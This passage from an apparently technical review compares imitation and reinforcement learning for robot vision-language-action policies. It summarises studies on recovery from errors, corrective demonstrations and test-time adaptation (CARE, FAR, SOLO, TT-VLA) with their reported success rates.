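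The learned correction doesn't change the scene, so it is closer to what a deployed robot could do. It is still trained by imitation, but the demonstrations begin after something has gone wrong. For comparison, a person who took control at the deviation succeeded in 82% of a smaller set of 50 scenarios.

### The same model trained by copying and by reward

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of OpenVLA by imitation and another by reward to pick up an object and place it in or on another. The imitation version copied demonstrations. The reward version first copied 140 demonstrations, then practised in simulation with PPO, earning reward for completing stages of the task.

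The training scenes used 16 tables, 16 objects, and different positions for the object and its destination. In the tests, the policy trained by reward did much better than the one trained by imitation when positions changed, including when the object moved during the attempt. It did moderately better with new objects, destinations and wordings of the instruction. The two policies did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed.

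In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran the reward-trained model on the same kinds of test and published a score for each change. The other OpenVLA model they tested had only a short warm-up on demonstrations, so it is not a fair comparison for the reward-trained model. The table shows their scores beside the result of the controlled comparison.

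| Change | Controlled comparison | OpenVLA after warm-up | OpenVLA after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | Large advantage for reward | 31.7% | 82.1% |
| Object moves during the task | Large advantage for reward | 36.3% | 81.3% |
| New wording of the instruction | Moderate advantage for reward | 49.6% | 86.7% |
| Unfamiliar table | About equal | 54.9% | 87.1% |
| Strong image noise | About equal | 30.0% | 69.2% |

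In each of the last two rows, the reward-trained model leads by more than 30 points, although the controlled comparison found no clear advantage for reward when appearance changes. Much of that lead probably comes from extra training of any kind, and the same may be true in the other rows. Still, the reward-trained model finished the task about four times out of five when somebody moved the object partway through.

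In PPO training, the model receives reward and also encounters the results of its own mistakes, whereas a set of good demonstrations contains few mistakes. Liu, Gao and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that learns from recorded pairs of better and worse runs. They used the task reward to decide which run in each pair was better, yet DPO did worse than PPO. They suggest that this was because the sparse reward made it hard to tell good runs from bad ones, and because the recorded data differed from what the model encountered when it acted. If the second reason is right, some of PPO's advantage comes from the model's own experience. However, they ran each method with only two random seeds.

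### Does this contradict the single-life study?

The single-life study also found that maximising reward works better than copying. Its case for returning to familiar states comes from adding a bonus to the reward for matching past successful behaviour, which Liu, Gao and colleagues did not test.

The good results of reward training count against any general claim that reward-driven agents recover badly, but the agents that achieved them were much better prepared. OpenVLA practised over many separate attempts, each in a freshly prepared scene, with objects in many positions, whereas the single-life gripper had practised with the mug always starting in the same place. A new position is probably less unusual for a model that has practised with many.

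The tests also measure different abilities. OpenVLA's training had ended before its tests began, so it had to rely on what it had already learned, whereas a single-life agent has to learn how to recover during its only attempt.

### Can copying catch up with better demonstrations?

If much of the benefit of reward training comes from the policy getting into trouble during training, demonstrations that begin in trouble should help too. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARE*. They first ran a policy 100 times and recorded how it went wrong at each stage, for example how far the gripper was from an object when it closed. They then created new failures with similar errors and collected short demonstrations of how to correct them. A motion planner supplied the corrections in simulation, and people supplied them on real robots.

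At deployment, CARE uses a separate monitor that compares the positions of the gripper, object and target. When something is wrong, the monitor gives the policy a corrective instruction, such as to grasp the object again, without changing the policy's weights. CARE learns from past success, in the form of corrective demonstrations, and uses no reward.

On seven difficult two-armed tasks, CARE raised the average success rate from 39.6% to 60.7% with π0 and from 17.4% to 33.1% with π0-FAST, a related model. The ordinary policies received an equal number of extra demonstrations of normal behaviour, so the comparison is fair in that respect. On four real-world tasks, CARE raised π0's success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%.

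Xiao and colleagues also tested the two parts of CARE separately with π0 on five simulated tasks. The unaided policy succeeded 31.6% of the time. The monitor alone raised this to 35.8%, the corrective demonstrations alone to 40.8%, and both together to 54.8%. The monitor helped much more once the policy had learned the corrections that the monitor prompted.

The mix of failures in the demonstrations also mattered. With the same number of corrections and the same range of errors, π0 averaged 56.6% when the errors followed the pattern of real failures and 44.4% when Xiao and colleagues drew them evenly from the range.

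Some unfamiliar situations require the robot to act differently from the start, before it has made any mistake. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) swapped objects or changed the goal in tasks that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 had learned from demonstrations. Success fell by at least 42 points in every test. The policies usually failed by repeating behaviour they had learned. In 381 specially designed trials with π0.5, 69% of runs repeated the original task, another known task or a mixture of known tasks, and only 4% produced movements with no recognisable purpose.

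When somebody moved the target object by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it, so these policies were not replaying fixed movements. But when two objects changed places, it often went to the usual place and picked up whatever was there. In all nine trials that combined a swap with a small shift, it tracked the wrong object to its new position. Its familiar behaviour was competent but aimed at the wrong object, and a matching agent faces the same kind of danger when the old route no longer leads to the goal.

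Chen, Hou and colleagues think this happens because the demonstrations are too narrow. If the bowl is always on the left, going left fits the data as well as looking for the bowl. More demonstrations of the same scenes do not distinguish between the two rules. Reward would not either, because both rules would earn full reward as long as the bowl stayed on the left.

They add demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different actions in visibly different scenes, and train on matching pairs together. In simulation, this raised π0.5's average success rate with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success in unseen positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40, with 400 demonstrations for each model. Imitation can therefore handle new positions much better when the examples vary in the right way. These tests didn't include a reward-trained model, so we can't tell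 how much of a gap would remain.

### Learning after deployment

All the training described so far happens before the robot starts its task. Other methods change a policy's weights after deployment, as the single-life agents did. These methods differ in what they learn from and in whether they learn soon enough to help with the current task.

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites and phone apps. Such an agent may get only one attempt at a task, because it cannot unsend an email or undo a purchase. The paper's method, SOLO, trains the agent after each attempt without any reward from the environment. A separate language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and SOLO trains the agent on those judged successful. If a failed attempt completed a smaller task along the way, SOLO can also train on that part, paired with a new instruction.

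At each point in these runs, SOLO takes the agent's four most probable next tokens and trains the agent to favour them over all others, in their existing proportions, rather than to copy the token actually chosen. If the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets become about 0.56, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11. In a version that copied the actual tokens, runs on the WebArena websites grew longer, and by the third pass through the tasks about three quarters of them reached the 30-step limit, compared with one in five with SOLO's own targets.

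Across three benchmarks and two agents, SOLO raised success rates by three to six percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 14.8% to 20.9% on VisualWebArena, even though only about half the runs that the judge accepted there were real successes. However, the weights change only after an attempt ends, so the agent can do better on later attempts but cannot recover during the one it is learning from. The benchmark also repeats every task three times, which may be more repetition than a real user would provide.

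*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) introduces Failure-Aware Retry, a method that updates the policy between attempts at the same task. After a failure, the robot arm returns to its starting pose but the objects stay where they are. The method then finds the actions after which the estimated value fell most, and trains the policy to prefer other actions it might have taken in the same states. It also adds small random changes to the next attempt.

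FAR uses both reward and past success. The outcome of each attempt shows whether the policy needs to change, and a value function trained on demonstrations identifies the bad actions and ranks the alternatives. This value function is trained mainly on actions in the data, which should limit the overestimates that, according to the single-life study, caused drifting.

Hao and colleagues tested FAR on small policies trained for single tasks, with up to five attempts in simulation.

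| Method | ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | RoboMimic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Repeated attempts without learning | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| FAR | 63.4% | 70.9% |

Roughly 70% of the gain came from trying again. The arm's return to a familiar pose may explain part of that, but the extra attempts would help anyway. On a subset of the tasks, random changes alone raised success from 68.3% to 72.0%, nearly as much as learning from failure alone, which raised it to 72.8%. Using both raised it to 74.9%. Training the policy only to avoid its failed actions, without giving it better ones to prefer, cut success to 61.3%, which is lower than for a policy that learned nothing.

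Test-time reinforcement learning can act sooner still. Liu, Liu and colleagues' method, TT-VLA, updates the policy during its only attempt. Another pretrained model looks at the camera images and estimates how much of the task is complete, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward at step t is the change in that estimate,

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}.

If progress rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the reward is 0.06, and if it then falls to 0.43, the reward is −0.03. The training signal is therefore a reward, although a model estimates it, and nothing draws the robot towards recorded states.

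With TT-VLA's reward, as with potential-based shaping, a robot gains nothing over a whole run by going in circles. But TT-VLA scores each action only by its immediate reward, so it would discourage a robot from undoing progress to recover, for instance by putting down an object to get a better grip.

Liu, Liu and colleagues used only immediate rewards because a single attempt of 160 steps is too short to learn a reliable value function. This also means TT-VLA doesn't rely on an old value function whose estimates could be wrong. In a short test on unfamiliar tables, OpenVLA succeeded 57.1% of the time with immediate rewards and 55.0% with a standard method that also counts later rewards.

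TT-VLA's gains are small but consistent. Across four models and 15 kinds of change, the success rate rose in 56 of the 60 comparisons and stayed the same in the other four. When the object moved during the task, OpenVLA improved from 36.3% to 42.9%, and the reward-trained OpenVLA from 81.3% to 86.3%. Each score comes from about 240 trials, so either gain, taken alone, could be due to chance.

TT-VLA updates its policy every eight steps, so it can make only about 20 updates before the attempt ends. That allows small corrections to a policy that nearly works, but leaves little time to learn a new way to recover. Single-life agents had up to 200,000 steps to learn. TT-VLA also receives a reward at every step, whereas the single-life agents in the mug and wind tasks received none until they succeeded. A reward based on estimated progress might have helped those agents too, even without a bonus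 for returning to familiar states.
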